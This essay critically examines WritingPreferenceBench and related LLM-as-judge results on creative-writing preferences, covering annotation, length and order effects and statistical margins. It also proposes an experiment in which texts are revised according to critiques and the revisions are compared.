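People choosing between two ordinary texts may prefer one because the other gets a fact wrong or ignores the assignment, so a model could match their choices just by spotting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and the open-source research community M-A-P. It has 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Each pair contains two models' responses to the same prompt, and human annotators scored one higher.

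The researchers had 20 models write five texts each for prompts in 51 genres, from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual mistakes or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

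Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 general models that they simply prompted to pick the better text. Guessing would score 50%. The prompted models averaged 53.9%, and the four reward models that only output a score averaged 52.7%. The researchers contrast these with reward models that write out their reasoning first, which they credit with 81.8%. They conclude that judging taste may require such reasoning. The full results give this much less support:

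| Reward model | Writes reasoning first | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | No | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | No | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | No | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | No | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 7B | Yes | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek 14B | Yes | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 73.3% | 81.8% |

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three over both languages is 64.6%. In English, RM-Mistral did as well as the larger of these two without writing any reasoning. Another reasoning model the same size as RM-R1 Qwen2.5 scored 25 points less in English, so reasoning alone can't explain RM-R1 Qwen2.5's success. Among the prompted models, the researchers found no advantage from reasoning.

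The results also probably contain a mistake. AceMath and Skywork Gemma are unrelated models, yet they have the same English scores in seven of the eight genre groups and the same average, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Leaving one set out would raise the 52.7% only to 53.5%, so the main finding for scoring-only models doesn't depend on the suspect figures.

Averages close to 50% can also include models that did much better or worse than guessing. With 1,200 English pairs, a model that guessed would usually score within about three points of 50%. Doubao 1.5 Pro, the best of the prompted models, scored 68.7% in English, far above chance, and OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, reliably below it. A model that does worse than guessing has consistent preferences that differ from the annotators'.

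Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much a model's score varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry. All but one of the 21 models' scores there are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs. Random guessing would score within that range, with two to nine pairs right, about 99% of the time. The extremes are therefore poor evidence that models judge some genres much better than others.

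### Whose taste, and how pure

The benchmark's two main claims, that its pairs record agreed preferences and that the texts in each pair differ in nothing but taste, are both only partly true.

The agreement rule is weaker than it looks, because it can exclude a pair only when somebody scores the two texts equally. If all three people have a preference, at least two must prefer the same text. The minimum gap in scores is more selective. In English, the chosen texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 3. This makes the near-chance results more surprising, but it also means that the benchmark barely tests fine distinctions between good texts.

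Only four annotators worked on the 1,200 English pairs. They trained together for eight hours and discussed their disagreements, so their recorded choices reflect tastes that had been partly aligned. The pairs can show that a model disagrees with these four people, but to show that it has poor taste, the researchers would need to recruit new readers, ideally of several kinds, and measure how often each agrees with the recorded choices. If a new reader agreed only 75% of the time, a model's 69% agreement would look respectable.

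Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagreed is reasonable, as is dropping a phrase on which a panel of editors disagrees, but it removes the cases in which taste differs most. A high score on the remaining pairs wouldn't show that a model can identify where competent readers can disagree, and a critic that can't do this may present a preference as a fault.

An automatic filter screened the texts for objective flaws, but the annotators' guidelines still covered logical consistency, grammar and adherence to the prompt, as well as factual accuracy for essays and reviews. If the filter missed an error and an annotator marked the text down for it, the pair would test error-spotting rather than taste.

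Length is the most visible difference that remains. The chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were much closer, at 962 and 792, because a minority of the chosen texts were very long. The lengths of the chosen texts also varied three times as much. Ying and colleagues suggest that mediocre writing converges on a formula while creative writing varies in length. The annotators may also just have been impressed by long texts. Scoring a program that always picks the longer text would help show how much length matters.

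### Later models, and the order of the texts

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of these pairs to more recent models as part of a larger test called LongJudgeBench. They showed every pair twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time, and averaged the results. They also reported how often a model's choice changed with the order.

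If a model always picks whichever text comes first, it is right once and wrong once on every pair and scores 50%. So if its choice changes with the order on a share *f* of the pairs, and it is right on a share *a* of the others, its overall score is:

*f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*a*

The last column of the table solves this for *a*, assuming that the models never declared a tie or failed to answer.

| Model | Overall score | Choice changed with order | Score on the other pairs |
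|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 have almost the same overall score for different reasons. DeepSeek's choice changed with the order of the texts for most pairs, but it was right about 72% of the time on the 100 or so pairs where its choice stayed the same. GLM was more consistent, but its consistent choices were right less often. Someone using DeepSeek to compare drafts could ask in both orders and ignore the answer whenever it changed, but would get no usable answer for most pairs. Kimi was the most consistent and only slightly better than chance, so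 a consistent model can still have different preferences from the annotators.

With 263 pairs, the margin of error on each overall score is about six points, so the top scores are clearly above chance but the bottom ones are not. Giving the models written criteria raised the average only from 57.7% to 57.8%. Newer models may do better, but they would need to score much higher before their choices could replace readers'.

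### Choosing is not commenting

A critic's job is to write comments that help someone improve a text, and a model can choose the better of two texts without being able to do this. It might choose by length, by a general impression or by a feature it never mentions. Similarly, when Saunders and colleagues tested their model on misleading summaries, it was better at estimating which summary had a fault than at identifying that summary through a critique.

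The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with its choice. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek R1 often praised precise vocabulary in its written reasoning, yet replacing the precise words lowered a passage's score by less than half a point, the smallest effect of any feature tested.

A model can also give sensible-sounding reasons for a doubtful choice. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with a model-written version of the scene. It preferred the model-written version and praised its clarity, emotional depth, imagery and pacing. A competent editor could make any of these comments, but a reader can't tell from their wording whether they are true of this text.

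Conversely, a critic might notice that the library essay becomes vague just where it needs a person, and still choose the wrong version of another essay. A low score on preference pairs is therefore a reason to doubt a critic's taste, but it doesn't show that the critic's comments are useless.

### Revise by the critique and compare

A more direct test is to act on the comments and see whether readers like the result. For essays, it could work like this:

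1. Collect drafts with their assignments and sources, and correct any objective flaws first.
2. Have each critic write a fixed number of comments on every draft, perhaps three.
3. Give the draft and the comments to a reviser, who may be a person or a model. The reviser makes only the changes that the comments call for, keeps to the word limit and doesn't know which critic wrote them.
4. Have the same reviser improve a fresh copy of the draft without any comments, and another with a short list of general advice, such as "cut clichés and be specific".
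5. Check the revisions against the sources, and record any new errors separately.
6. Show readers two versions at a time, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better.

The revisions in step 4 are essential because a good reviser can improve a draft without help. Suppose readers prefer the revision based on a critic's comments to the original draft in 75 cases out of 100, but prefer it to the revision made without comments in only 52. Nearly all of the improvement then came from the reviser. If readers clearly prefer the revision based on the critic's comments to the one made without comments, but like it only as much as the one based on general advice, the critic's comments on that draft were no more useful than general advice.

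The reviser can also hide the difference between a good critic and a bad one. In the ranking experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model rewrote faulty stretches of text. A professional writer had chosen the stretches in half of the paragraphs, and the model had chosen them in the other half. The two kinds of edit received the same average rank, 1.99 out of 3. The researchers conclude that the model's weakness was in rewriting faults rather than finding them. But the model's choices may also have been as good as the professional's, since even professionals only partly agree about what to mark.

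When acting on comments, models also simplified overwritten prose well but mostly failed to fix a lack of specific detail. If the reviser has the same weakness, a critic that writes "cut this metaphor" will look better than one that writes "show one person who needs this library", even if readers would gain more from the second suggestion. A professional editor would be a fairer reviser, though slower and more expensive. Using two or three revisers would show whether the critics' ranking depends on the reviser.

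The reviser also needs the right material to act on the comment about the library. A novelist can invent a boy at a crowded kitchen table, but a writer for the town newspaper needs a source that mentions someone like him. Without one, the reviser has to ignore a good comment or make something up. Blind readers might well prefer the invented boy, so someone has to check the facts before the readers vote.

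When a single revision applies all three comments, the experimenter can't tell which of them helped. One may have improved the ending while another spoiled the opening. Making a separate revision for each comment would show this, but it triples the work and misses comments that are useful only together. No version of the test can credit advice to leave a good passage alone, because following it changes nothing.

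The experimenter should interpret the readers' votes as carefully as in the test with degraded passages. If the critic's revision wins on 58 of 100 drafts, for example, the result is still compatible with a tie. The experimenter should also report results separately for different kinds of reader, such as editors and subscribers to the town newspaper, since following a comment may please one group and put off the other.
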